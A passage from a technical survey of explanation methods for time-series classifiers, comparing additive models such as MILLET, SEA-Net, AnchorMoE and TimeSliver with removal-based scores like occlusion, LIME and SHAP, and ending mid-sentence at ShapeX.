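Many participants scored close to chance even with a perfect highlight. Of the 51 in that group, 23 got at least 80% right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. With an overlap of 70% or less, nobody scored above 75%. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. Across all groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, not the signal underneath, when asked what pattern the classifier used.

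These results don't carry over directly, because patch overlays mostly widen a highlight instead of shifting it. But a fixed grid of patches also causes shifts. If an event is exactly as long as a patch of 10 steps, a stride of 5 guarantees that some patch covers at least 80% of it, as long as the patches reach both ends of the series. If the patches don't overlap, the best match can cover as little as 50%, and Baer and colleagues' participants were barely better than chance even at a higher overlap than that. This is another reason to use a small stride.

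PatchX's colours would also make the same test too easy. A reader could often guess the label by counting orange bars, without understanding the signal. A fair test would have to hide the classes and show only where the important patches are.

Experts can also struggle to interpret heatmaps. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) showed two physicians heatmaps from a network that predicts a patient's sex from a ten-second heart recording. The physicians expected the same part of each heartbeat to be highlighted, but it usually wasn't, and they couldn't link the highlights to any consistent feature. Their confidence in the network fell. About 93% of the heatmaps for women were almost entirely dark, and the physicians suspected that the network had learned what men's recordings look like and labelled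 everything else "female".

This is a small study of a task that doctors can't do themselves, and the network was only 74% accurate. Lower confidence may even have been the right response. Still, the study shows that any overlay may have nothing to highlight when a class is defined by the absence of something.

Other studies asked people which explanations they prefer, with varying results. Jeyakumar et al. (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, found that people preferred similar examples to other kinds of explanation for images, audio and sensor data. Medical professionals surveyed for *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025) preferred highlighted heart recordings to being shown what changes would give a recording a different label. Most participants in the user study in Pourghasem's *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series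 Classification Models* (2025) found a highlighted plot with a written explanation the most helpful.

Preferences are weak evidence that people understand what they see. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 37% of participants who saw the least accurate heatmaps agreed that they understood how the classifier worked, though as a group they did little better than guessing. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their own accuracy only when the heatmap was fully correct, and then weakly to moderately.

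## Classifiers whose output is a sum of segment contributions

In PatchX, a patch's probability can differ from its effect on the label because a separately trained classifier turns the patch predictions into the final answer. Several other models do without that classifier. They give each segment $p$ a contribution $A(p,c)$ to each class $c$ and add up the contributions to get the logit:

$$u_c = b_c + \sum_p A(p,c)$$

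where $b_c$ is a constant. The overlay can then show the contributions themselves, with no need to trace votes through a second model.

Training also differs, because the loss applies only to the label of the whole series and no patch needs its own label. Training adjusts all the contributions together until their sum gives the right class. In the 50-step example, inherited labels force a patch classifier to give every flat patch a probability of 0.5625 for "normal". With a sum, a flat patch can contribute 0 to the "anomaly" logit and each of the two peak patches can contribute 4, with a constant of −4 added to the total. If the "normal" logit is always 0, the "anomaly" logit is −4 for a normal series and 4 for an anomalous one, and the correct class gets a probability of 0.98 in both cases.

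However, training doesn't fully determine the contributions. If we add 1 to every patch's contribution to "anomaly" and subtract 9 from the constant, every prediction stays the same, but the flat patches now appear to support "anomaly". Adding the same amount to a patch's contributions to both classes also leaves the predictions unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Taking the difference between a patch's contributions to two classes and comparing it across patches is therefore safer than relying on the sign of a single number.

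### BagNet, the strict case

The clearest example of this design comes from image recognition. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, introduced BagNet, a network for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. BagNet computes 2,048 features for each small square of a picture, applies the same linear classifier to every square, and averages the results. With $P$ squares and features $f_p$, the logit is

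$$u_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \left(w_c \cdot f_p + b_c\right)$$

As with class activation maps, averaging the features first and classifying the average would give the same logit, but here each feature depends on only a small part of the picture. In an ordinary image network, the features at one position can depend on the whole picture, so it's unclear which part a contribution belongs to. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the 3×3 filters in ResNet-50, a standard network, with 1×1 filters, which cannot combine neighbouring positions. This limits the receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version, in pictures 224 pixels wide.

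Each contribution therefore depends on its own square and nothing else. If $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ are changes to parts of the picture $x$ that are farther apart than the width of a square, their effects on the logit simply add up:

$$u(x) - u\Big(x+\sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[u(x) - u(x+\delta_i)\big]$$

This would fail with a nonlinear classifier at the end, such as PatchX's random forest.

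The restriction lowers accuracy less than one might expect. With squares 33 pixels wide, the correct class was among BagNet's top five guesses for 87.6% of pictures. With squares 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, an influential early deep network. BagNet processes about 155 pictures per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because its layers shrink the picture less.

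The contributions also showed that BagNet relies on some odd cues. For example, it often identifies the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to photograph the fish while holding it up. An ordinary network might well do the same, but this would be harder to establish.

### MILLET and its pooling rules

Most neural networks for time series compute features at every time step, average them over time and classify the average. MILLET instead scores each time step before averaging. Let $z_j$ be the features at step $j$ of a series with $t$ steps, and let $\psi$ be the classifier that turns features into class scores. Some versions also use an attention weight $a_j$ between 0 and 1, which a small extra network computes from $z_j$. Early and colleagues compared four pooling rules:

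| Pooling | Logits | Explanation for step $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | $\psi\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_j a_j z_j\right)$ | $a_j$ |
| Instance | $\frac{1}{t}\sum_j \psi(z_j)$ | $\psi(z_j)$ |
| Additive | $\frac{1}{t}\sum_j \psi(a_j z_j)$ | $a_j\,\psi(a_j z_j)$ |
| Conjunctive | $\frac{1}{t}\sum_j a_j\,\psi(z_j)$ | $a_j\,\psi(z_j)$ |

Attention pooling shows how much each step counts but not which class it supports. The other three rules give each class a separate score, which can be negative. On a dataset of electricity use by kitchen appliances, for example, long stretches just above zero supported "washing machine", while short spikes above five counted against it.

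The researchers proposed conjunctive pooling, in which a time step gets a large score only if it has both a high attention weight and strong evidence from the classifier. They expected this rule to be more robust because the attention weights cannot alter the features the classifier receives.

The rules are more alike than they look, though, because $\psi$ is a single linear layer in all of MILLET's experiments. If we write it as $\psi(z) = Wz + b$, attention pooling and additive pooling both give

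$$W\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_j a_j z_j\right) + b$$

and conjunctive pooling gives the same expression with $b$ multiplied by the average attention weight. The explanations differ more than the logits do. With additive pooling, the displayed score applies the attention weight a second time, so the scores no longer add up to the logit. With conjunctive pooling they do, once divided by $t$.

MILLET adds a fixed wave pattern to the features to mark each time step's position. Under instance pooling, this pattern adds the same constant to the logits of every series of a given length, so it cannot help the prediction. But it still contributes to each time step's score, so part of the overlay can be identical for every series.

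Early and colleagues tested the rules on 85 datasets from the UCR archive with three networks: FCN, a plain convolutional network; ResNet, which adds shortcut connections between layers; and InceptionTime. They also used WebTraffic, an artificial dataset of their own. Each result comes from an ensemble of five networks, and the accuracies are percentages:

| Pooling | UCR, FCN | UCR, ResNet | UCR, InceptionTime | WebTraffic, average of the three |
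|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 82.8 | 84.3 | 85.3 | 85.0 |
| Attention | 78.1 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| Instance | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 86.1 |
| Additive | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| Conjunctive | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 86.9 |

With FCN, the accuracies of attention and additive pooling differ by more than five points on average, even though the two rules compute the same logits from the same quantities. Chance in training or some detail of the implementation must be responsible, so the much smaller differences elsewhere in the table don't show that one rule is better than another.

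The comparison with ordinary averaging is more informative. With InceptionTime, conjunctive pooling had a mean accuracy 0.3 points higher than ordinary averaging and did at least as well on 48 of the 85 datasets. It tended to do worse on datasets with few training series and better on those with many. Hydra-MultiRocket, one of the best conventional methods, scored 85.7%. A built-in explanation doesn't seem to reduce accuracy or improve it much.

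On a dataset of fish outlines, MILLET with conjunctive pooling took about 8 milliseconds to classify a series and explain the result. SHAP took 6.5 seconds to explain the same model.

Each series in WebTraffic imitates a week of visits to a website, measured every ten minutes (1,008 time steps). The dataset has 500 training series and 500 test series in ten classes. One class is normal traffic, and another has isolated spikes. In the other eight, a random stretch of six hours to two days is altered, for example by smoothing it, reversing it or cutting it to almost zero. Because the positions of the changes are known, the dataset can also test localisation.

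Conjunctive InceptionTime classified 94.0% of the WebTraffic test series correctly, compared with 93.4% with ordinary averaging. It was least accurate on series with an added peak, at 76%, and labelled most of the ones it missed "normal". In some of these errors, the contributions to the "peak" class were positive exactly where the peak was, but their sum was too small for the network to predict that class. The contributions therefore show that the network had detected the peak, which the predicted label alone could not show.

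### SEA-Net and the strongest time steps

Averaging over a long series dilutes a short event. If ten of WebTraffic's 1,008 steps each provide evidence of 5 for a class and the rest provide none, the average is only 0.05. Rehman and Mondal (2026), in *SEA-Net*, propose averaging only the strongest evidence for each class. With $e_{j,c}$ as the evidence of step $j$ for class $c$, which is its class score times an attention weight specific to that class, their top-k pooling computes

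$$u_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in S_c} e_{j,c}, \qquad m = \lceil \kappa\, t \rceil$$

where $S_c$ contains the $m$ steps with the largest evidence for class $c$, and $\kappa$ is the fraction of steps to keep. At the usual setting of 0.1, $m$ is 101 for WebTraffic, and the ten steps in the example raise the logit to about 0.5 instead of 0.05. With $\kappa = 1$, the rule is ordinary averaging again.

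The sum keeps only the largest values, which are the ones most in favour of a class, so it usually leaves out evidence against that class. The spikes that counted against "washing machine" in MILLET might have no influence here, except through their support for another class. SEA-Net's explanation shows the evidence at all 1,008 steps, including the 907 that the sum leaves out. An overlay of the actual contributions would be zero at those 907 steps.

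Rehman and Mondal's other aim was to make the network small enough for microcontrollers, which often have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory. SEA-Net has 41,324 parameters, compared with 423,707 for MILLET with InceptionTime, and needs about an eleventh of the arithmetic. Most of its filters process one feature channel at a time, and a narrow layer then mixes the channels. Replacing MILLET's conjunctive pooling with ordinary averaging would save only 1,041 parameters, so the explanation adds little to MILLET's size. However, Rehman and Mondal did not run SEA-Net on a microcontroller, and it needs more memory than MILLET for intermediate results.

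The accuracies were:

| Model | WebTraffic | 85 UCR datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-Net | 93.1 | 81.0 |
| MILLET, with SEA-Net's shorter training | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| MILLET, with its original training, re-run | 91.8 | – |
| MILLET, published | 92.4 | 84.5 |

(The published figures appear to be averages over single networks, which is why they are lower than the ensemble results above.)

SEA-Net's 4.3-point lead on WebTraffic is partly due to the shorter training. MILLET's original recipe trains the network almost four times as long, which reduces the lead to about one point. That is within the variation between SEA-Net's three runs, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Rehman and Mondal also developed SEA-Net on WebTraffic, which gives it an advantage there. A variant with 61,740 parameters has a more convincing result, with an accuracy of 95.5% and a standard deviation of 0.2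 points.

On the UCR datasets, SEA-Net was less accurate than MILLET even with equal training. A wider version of SEA-Net reached 82.9% accuracy, slightly higher than MILLET under the same conditions, with 36% fewer parameters. The smaller model's lower accuracy is therefore probably due to its size, not its design. Top-k pooling made no clear difference to accuracy; Rehman and Mondal recommend it for its explanations.

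### AnchorMoE, from patch to logit

MILLET and SEA-Net score single time steps. AnchorMoE, by Xie and colleagues, adds up contributions from patches and so is closer to PatchX. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which several small networks, the experts, share the work and a router assigns inputs to them. AnchorMoE computes a label as follows:

1. A convolutional layer turns each patch, with all its channels, into a vector that also includes the patch's position. The model then adds two kinds of information: how much energy the patch has in different frequency bands, and how similar the patch is to the average of all patches in the series.
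2. The router gives each patch a probability for each expert. The model keeps only the few most probable experts and rescales their probabilities into weights $w_{p,r}$ that sum to one.
3. Each chosen expert $r$ produces class logits $o_{p,r}$ for the patch, along with a reliability $\kappa_{p,r}$ between 0 and 1. The logits of the patch are $\ell_p = \sum_r w_{p,r}\,\kappa_{p,r}\,o_{p,r}$.
4. The reliability gate weights the patches against each other. The overall reliability of a patch is $s_p = \sum_r w_{p,r}\,\kappa_{p,r}$, and its weight is $\pi_p = s_p / \sum_i s_i$.
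5. The logits of the series are the weighted sum of the patch logits.

The contribution of patch $p$ to class $c$ is therefore

$$A(p,c) = \pi_p\,\ell_{p,c}$$

and these contributions add up exactly to the logit. Reliability enters twice, through $\ell_p$ and through $\pi_p$. In a series with many patches, halving the reliability of one patch cuts its contribution to about a quarter.

The training loss has two additions. One discourages the experts from handling similar patches. The model averages the patches each expert receives, weighted by the router's probabilities, and the loss penalises averages that point in similar directions. These averages are the "anchors" in the model's name.

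The other addition trains the reliability gate. The gate's target is the absolute value of the patch's logit for the predicted class, calculated without the reliability factor and divided by the largest such value in the series. The name "reliability" is slightly misleading, because the gate measures how strongly a patch counts for or against the predicted class, not how often such patches are right. The target uses the predicted class instead of the true one and ignores the logit's sign, so a patch with strong evidence against that class also gets a high value.

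Xie and colleagues compared AnchorMoE with nine other classifiers on 18 datasets from the UEA archive, a standard collection of multichannel time series. AnchorMoE had the best accuracy on 14 of them, counting ties, and the second best on the other four. Its accuracy averaged 84.7%, compared with 81.9% for MPTSNet, which had the next-best average rank. Its largest lead over the runner-up was five percentage points, on RacketSports, a dataset of players' wrist movements.

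Two of AnchorMoE's four second places are almost meaningless, since every model involved scored above 99%. The other two are more informative about the design. On InsectWingbeat, AnchorMoE scored 65.1% and MiniRocket, which summarises a series with thousands of simple filters, scored 65.9%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to a diffuse texture that runs through the recordings, so that no short stretch stands out. On PEMS-SF, a road-traffic dataset, MPTSNet beat AnchorMoE by 92.9% to 90.7%, which they attribute to correlations across all the sensors. These explanations are plausible but untested, and the 0.8-point gap on InsectWingbeat is smaller than the standard deviation of AnchorMoE's own runs on that dataset.

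The comparison has some weaknesses. AnchorMoE's patch length and number of experts were chosen separately for each dataset, and several of the competing models, such as PatchTST and FEDformer, were designed for forecasting. InceptionTime and PatchX are missing. PatchX is also missing from the accuracy comparisons for MILLET, SEA-Net and TimeSliver, so there is no direct evidence of how much accuracy a patch-based sum gains over PatchX's separate second stage.

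### TimeSliver and sums over very short segments

*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest among time-series classifiers to BagNet's strict design. It moves a fixed-length window along the series one step at a time and describes each segment in two ways. A single convolutional layer computes learned features $Q_{kj}$ for segment $k$. Separately, the model sorts each channel's values into a fixed number of bins, from low to high, and records the fraction $Z_{ki}$ of the segment's time steps that fall into each bin.

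It then multiplies every bin fraction by every learned feature and adds up the products over all segments:

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k Z_{ki}\,Q_{kj}$$

A linear layer with weights $w_{ij}^c$ turns these totals into logits. Apart from a possible constant, the logit is therefore a sum over segments, with the contributions

$$A(k,c) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^c\,Z_{ki}\,Q_{kj}$$

Suppose there are two bins, "low" and "high", and one learned feature. A segment of four steps has one low value and three high ones, so its bin fractions are 0.25 and 0.75. If its learned feature is 2 and the weights are −1 for "low" and 3 for "high", the segment contributes 2 × (−0.25 + 2.25) = 4 to the logit.

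This calculation uses only the segment and, in some versions, its position. Pandey and colleagues used very short segments, of one to ten steps, for the seven datasets on which they studied explanations. Their models for these datasets had about 5,000 to 21,000 parameters.

TimeSliver displays rescaled scores instead of these contributions. For each combination of bin and feature, it separates the products that raise the logit from those that lower it, divides them by the largest such product in the series, and multiplies by the size of the weight. The scores therefore don't add up to the logit. Suppose two combinations both have a weight of 1, and their largest products are 10 and 0.01. The segments with these products contribute 10 and 0.01 to the logit, but each gets a score of 1. The researchers argue that rescaling prevents large values from attracting attention merely because they are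 large. They also show that, without rescaling, the scores would add up to the logit if all segments raised it or all lowered it, and that removing the rescaling did little harm in their localisation tests. Plotting the contributions would better show what the model computed.

It is also unclear whether the final layer is linear. The equations describe a linear layer, but an appendix describes a "fully connected neural network layer" as capturing products of values from opposite ends of a series. The phrase may just be another name for the linear layer, but if the layer includes a nonlinear step, the logit is no longer a sum of contributions from single segments.

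On 26 UEA datasets, TimeSliver averaged 75.6%, compared with 74.3% for the next best models, InceptionTime and RLPAM. Its lead over InceptionTime depends on AtrialFibrillation, where TimeSliver scored 73% and InceptionTime 22%. That one dataset adds about two points to the difference between their averages. On audio recordings, TimeSliver scored 55.2%, compared with 63.3% for a nearest-neighbour method. In the explanation study, it was six points less accurate than an ordinary convolutional network at recognising sleep stages, and four points less accurate on FordA.

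On FordA, TimeSliver reached 88% with ten-step segments, while PatchX did little better than guessing with patches of that length. The conditions weren't equal, because Pandey and colleagues used a smaller selection of the data and a stride of 1. Still, TimeSliver's result casts doubt on the idea that ten steps are too short to tell the classes apart. Perhaps each segment contains slight evidence of the class, and the sum over 491 segments is enough. A patch classifier could easily lose this evidence when it reduces each patch to a vote for one class.

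### An exact sum does not need independent terms

All of these models compute their logits as exact sums, but the terms aren't necessarily independent of each other, because a term can depend on signal far outside its own segment.

AnchorMoE shows this most clearly because its patch weights have to sum to one. Take a series with just two patches, A and B, and a single expert, and leave aside the comparison with the average patch. A patch with a peak has a logit of 5 for "anomaly" and a reliability of 0.8. A flat patch has a logit of 0 and a reliability of 0.2. The formulas above then give:

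| Series | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in A, B flat | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Peaks in both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Patch A is the same in both series, but its contribution falls from 3.2 to 2.0 when a peak appears in B, because the two patches now share the weight equally. Both rows are correct for what the model computed. Someone who saw only the second row might conclude that the logit would be 2.0 without the peak in B, but it would be 3.2. If each patch's term were independent of the other patches, the second peak would add another 3.2 and raise the logit to 6.4.

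In the actual model, the comparison with the average patch links the contributions further.

In MILLET, the dependence is more limited. Each time step's score and attention weight come only from the features at that step, and dividing by the length of the series affects all steps equally. But with InceptionTime, those features depend on up to 235 time steps, so a change can alter contributions up to 117 steps away. SEA-Net has a wider receptive field of up to 667 steps. It also selects only the strongest steps, so a stronger event elsewhere in the series can push an earlier event out of the selection and reduce its contribution to zero.

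| Model | Signal that can change a contribution |
|---|---|
| BagNet | Its own square of the picture |
| TimeSliver | Its own segment, one to ten steps in the explanation study |
| MILLET with InceptionTime | Up to 235 steps around the time point |
| SEA-Net | Up to 667 steps, and anything that changes the selection |
| AnchorMoE | The whole series |

This dependence on context may make the classifier more accurate, since whether a heartbeat is abnormal can depend on the patient's other heartbeats. But the more context a contribution includes, the less it can be attributed to the highlighted segment alone.

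Independent terms make it easier to predict how a change to the signal would affect the logit, but subtracting a segment's original contribution isn't enough. If someone flattens a peak in a series that TimeSliver classifies, the flattened segments have their own contributions, which may not be zero.

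## Measuring segments by removing them from a trained classifier's input

AnchorMoE, MILLET and the other models that sum contributions only help people who are willing to train a new classifier. A factory that has spent months validating a classifier that flags faulty motors will want explanations of that classifier. It can get them by overwriting part of a recording, running the classifier again and checking how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, follow this principle. They differ in how they remove part of the input, which output they measure and how they turn the measurements into scores.

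Suppose we cut a series into $n$ segments and call the set of all of them $D$. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output for one class, such as its probability, when the segments in the set $S$ keep their original values and the rest are replaced. The output for the original series is then $v(D)$. Computing $v$ for each new set takes one call to the classifier.

### Sliding a window over the signal

The simplest method is occlusion. It overwrites the values inside a window at the start of the series, runs the classifier, restores the values and moves the window along by one stride. The score of window $i$ is the drop in the output:

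$$a_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

The windows can overlap, and the method needs one call per window plus one for the original series.

In the 50-step example, suppose an existing classifier gives "anomaly" a probability of 0.98 when the peak is present and 0.02 when it is absent. Nine ten-step windows with a stride of five require ten calls, including one on the original series. The two windows that cover the peak score 0.96. The other seven score 0 because removing them leaves the peak in the input, whereas the patch classifier gave those flat patches a background score of 0.44 for "anomaly".

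If an event is longer than the window, the classifier may still detect it from the part that remains, and every position then scores close to zero. A longer window avoids this but locates the event less precisely.

### LIME: random removals and a linear model

Occlusion removes one piece at a time, so it gives no information about what happens when several are missing. LIME removes random combinations:

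1. Cut the series into segments.
2. Make many copies of the series, and overwrite a random selection of segments in each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how similar it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which segments are present.

The coefficients of the linear model are the segment scores. With $\pi(S)$ as the weight of a copy that keeps the segments in $S$, they are the values $b_1, \dots, b_n$ that minimise

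$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i - v(S)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i b_i^2$$

The last term keeps the coefficients small, which stops the model from fitting noise in the sample. A common choice of weight is $\pi = e^{-\delta^2/\sigma^2}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the copy and the original and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls. In *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives*, Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio measure that distance with dynamic time warping, which can stretch one series in time to match the other.

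Tran, Zhang and colleagues, in *InteDisUX*, describe several ways this can fail. Copies with many missing segments can be so far from the original that their weights nearly vanish, which pushes the scores towards zero. On Chinatown, a dataset of pedestrian counts, every copy of one series stayed in the same class, so the linear model had no change to explain. They also object that LIMESegment, a variant that used three segments in their comparison, can produce only eight different copies, so a sample of 100 is mostly duplicates. The duplicates seem harmless for methods of this kind, because eight calls to the classifier already cover every combination. Having only three segments is a bigger drawback, because they can't locate the evidence very precisely.

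Tran and colleagues avoid random removals by using integrated gradients. They move in small steps from a neutral baseline series to the real one, add up how strongly the output responds to each value along the way, and sum the results over each segment. This requires access to the network's gradients, so it doesn't work for a classifier that one can only query. When they kept LIMESegment's segments and changed only the scoring, a faithfulness measure improved on 11 of 12 datasets. Their full method, which also merges neighbouring segments, beat three LIME-based methods on all 12, but this comparison favours it because it uses the same measure to decide which segments to merge.

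### Shapley values over segments

SHAP applies the Shapley value to segments in the same way as to PatchX's votes. Written over sets of segments instead of orders, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the segments in $S$ come before segment $i$ in a random order.

Unlike PatchX's small second stage, an existing classifier has to run in full for every set of segments, and there are $2^n$ sets. One can instead sample random orders and add the segments one by one, as Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, do:

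| Method | Calls to the classifier | 10 segments | 30 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $n+1$ | 11 | 31 |
| Shapley values, 50 random orders | at most $50(n-1)+2$ | 452 | 1,452 |
| Shapley values, exact | $2^n$ | 1,024 | about 1.07 billion |

Kernel SHAP, another approximation, follows the LIME recipe with a particular choice of weights. As Covert and colleagues explain, the linear model's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the fit covers all sets, has no penalty on the coefficients, and uses

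$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the full and empty sets, so the model must match the classifier exactly on those two. If only the full series and the copies missing one segment have nonzero weight, the same method gives the occlusion scores. LIME can therefore give quite different scores depending on its weights.

Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, used Kernel SHAP to compare time-series classifiers on 33 datasets, with at most 30 segments per series and 1,000 random removals per run. They warn that too few segments can merge several meaningful peaks into one, while too many make the scores noisy unless the number of removals also increases. When they compared classifiers on the same Gun-Draw recording from GunPoint, a shapelet classifier relied mostly on the absence of a dip at the end, whereas WEASEL, which counts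 recurring patterns, relied mostly on the drawing of the gun.

Other methods learn a mask that hides as much of the series as possible while leaving the prediction unchanged. According to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), learned masks have been more successful on time series than adaptations of LIME and SHAP. But many mask-learning methods score single time steps and need a smoothness penalty to produce continuous stretches.

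### When either peak is enough, or both are needed

Suppose a recording has two peaks, A and B, in separate segments. One classifier outputs 1 for "anomaly" if it detects at least one peak, and another outputs 1 only if it detects both. Otherwise, each outputs 0.

| Peaks present | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

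If either peak is enough, A alone raises the output from 0 to 1, but removing A from the full recording changes nothing because B is still there. If both are needed, A alone does nothing, but removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value averages the two orders in which A can arrive:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big]$$

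This gives ½(1) + ½(0) for the first classifier and ½(0) + ½(1) for the second. The scores of A, and by symmetry of B, are therefore:

| Score of each peak | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 1 | 0 |
| On removal | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Classifying a segment on its own shows whether it is enough for the label, while removing it shows whether the label depends on it, given the rest of the recording. An engineer needs the first result to learn whether a vibration is a sign of a fault, and the second to learn whether the alarm would have gone off without it. Shapley values divide the credit sensibly between two peaks that are redundant and between two that work only together, but they don't distinguish these cases. Reporting the scores for each peak alone and for its removal would distinguish them.

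LIME with equal weights on all four combinations also gives each peak ½, before any penalty. The more weight it gives to copies close to the original, the closer its scores are to occlusion's. This matters in practice because real recordings often contain repeated patterns. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features that matter together.

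Testing a segment on its own is also harder for an ordinary classifier than for a patch classifier. A patch classifier has trained on isolated patches, but an ordinary classifier has probably never received a series with one real segment and filler everywhere else. Occlusion changes only one window, so its inputs stay closer to real recordings. Shapley values depend heavily on inputs with many segments replaced by filler, because they average a segment's effect over orderings in which it is equally likely to be added first, last or anywhere in between.

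### What takes the place of a removed segment

Most classifiers can't accept a series with a gap, so removing a segment means overwriting it. The altered series often looks unlike any real data, which makes the classifier's response to it unreliable. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw of removal-based methods. Every common replacement value has this problem in some form.

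- Zeros create jumps at the edges of the segment. In a GunPoint recording, zeros in the middle of the plateau would look as if the hand had dropped partway and come back up almost instantly.
- The training average at each time step is usually smoother, but it mixes the classes. Point recordings end with a dip and Gun-Draw recordings don't, so the average contains a shallower dip. Using it would remove only part of the dip from a Point recording and would add a small one to a Gun-Draw recording.
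- Random noise avoids an artificially flat stretch but adds jitter that a smooth hand movement never has.
- A straight line between the two ends of the segment avoids jumps. In a heart recording, however, a line in place of a beat could look like a pause in the rhythm, which may itself be abnormal.
- Values from a series of another class are realistic within the segment but may not fit the signal on either side. They also change the question to what distinguishes the two series. If both contain the same pattern in the same place, the swap has no effect there, even if the classifier relies on the pattern.

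Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2024), in *SSET*, use values from another class to explain a classifier that recognises emotional states from body sensors. Their method first swaps whole channels, one at a time, with the same channel of a nearby training series from a different class. It keeps the channels whose replacement lowers the predicted probability below a threshold. In most test recordings, one channel was enough. A window then slides along that channel, replacing the values inside it with those of the other series. The window starts at three time steps and widens until the probability falls far enough. Widening helps with events longer than the first window, and the score includes a bonus for short windows.

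Combining an input with training data can still produce an unrealistic series, contrary to Fouladgar and colleagues' claim that using training data guarantees realistic inputs. The method might pair the heartbeat of a calm person with the breathing of a frightened one, or join two signals at different levels. Choosing nearby training series reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

A single replacement series may also be unusual, or so similar to the original that nothing changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over ten random replacements from each class. Drawing equally from each class prevents a common class from dominating the average. With 1,000 removals for each replacement, one explanation in a two-class problem needs about 20,000 classifier calls.

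The choice of replacement values often makes little difference to the measured quality of an explanation. Kim and Park scored a forecasting model's inputs using averages, zeros and noise as replacements, and the results differed by less than 5%. Papadeas and colleagues found that zeros and the training average usually performed about equally well with SHAP. In preliminary tests, replacements from several random training series did slightly better, but the computation SHAP requires grows in proportion to the number of replacements.

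There are exceptions. Mekonnen and colleagues got a fidelity score of 0.64 with zeros and 0.44 with means on GunPoint, and 0.76 with zeros and 0.67 with means on ECG200, a heartbeat dataset. With MiniRocket on GunPoint, Papadeas and colleagues found that the training average was better by one measure and zeros were better by another. Those measures also overwrite parts of the series, so they may cause part of the disagreement. A simple precaution is to compute the scores with two replacements and keep only the segments that stand out in both.

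### Where to cut

The segments also have to come from somewhere. Papadeas and colleagues compared eight ways of cutting a series for SHAP. One makes all segments equally long, and most of the others look for points where the signal's behaviour changes. The five datasets cover a wide range:

| Dataset | What it records | Steps | Channels | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | Hand position | 150 | 1 | 2 |
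| UWAVE | Hand acceleration during gestures | 315 | 3 | 8 |
| EOG | Eye movements | 1,250 | 2 | 12 |
| KeplerLightCurves | Brightness of stars | 4,767 | 1 | 7 |
| MilitaryPress | Body positions during an exercise | 161 | 8 | 4 |

The researchers explained four classifiers: MiniRocket, a random forest, the neural network ResNet, and QUANT, which summarises intervals of the series by their quantiles. For most combinations of dataset and classifier, neither the cutting method nor the replacement made much difference. Equal segments usually did as well as the more elaborate ones and took almost no computation. (Where lengths did vary, dividing each score by its segment's length helped.)

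The other methods often produced nearly equal segments, so the study provides less evidence about very different ways of cutting. Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method. This is plausible, given the trade-off between resolution and noise, but they report no experiment that varies the number while keeping the method fixed.

Three combinations of classifier and dataset stood out. For MiniRocket on GunPoint and MilitaryPress, the choice of replacement values influenced the results most. For ResNet on KeplerLightCurves, the way the series was cut into segments also mattered. Three methods cut the star recordings into a mixture of very long and very short segments. They did worse than the others when the evaluation replaced segments with one kind of noise and better when it used the overall mean, so it's unclear whether uneven segments help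 there.

Kim and Park got mixed results on ETTm1, a dataset for forecasting the load on an electrical transformer. Their method groups related channels and cuts each group where its statistical behaviour changes. They tested how much the forecast deteriorates when the top-scoring parts are removed, so a higher score is better. With related channels grouped, their cuts scored 25.86 and the same number of equal segments scored 23.25. When each channel was its own group, equal segments did better, scoring 20.79 against 18.15. Equal segments are therefore a sensible default, and trying a few different lengths can show whether the explanation is stable.

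### ShapeX: segments from learned patterns

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, object that equal segments can split a meaningful pattern or merge it with unrelated signal. Their method, ShapeX, places segments where the series matches learned patterns. It works as follows:

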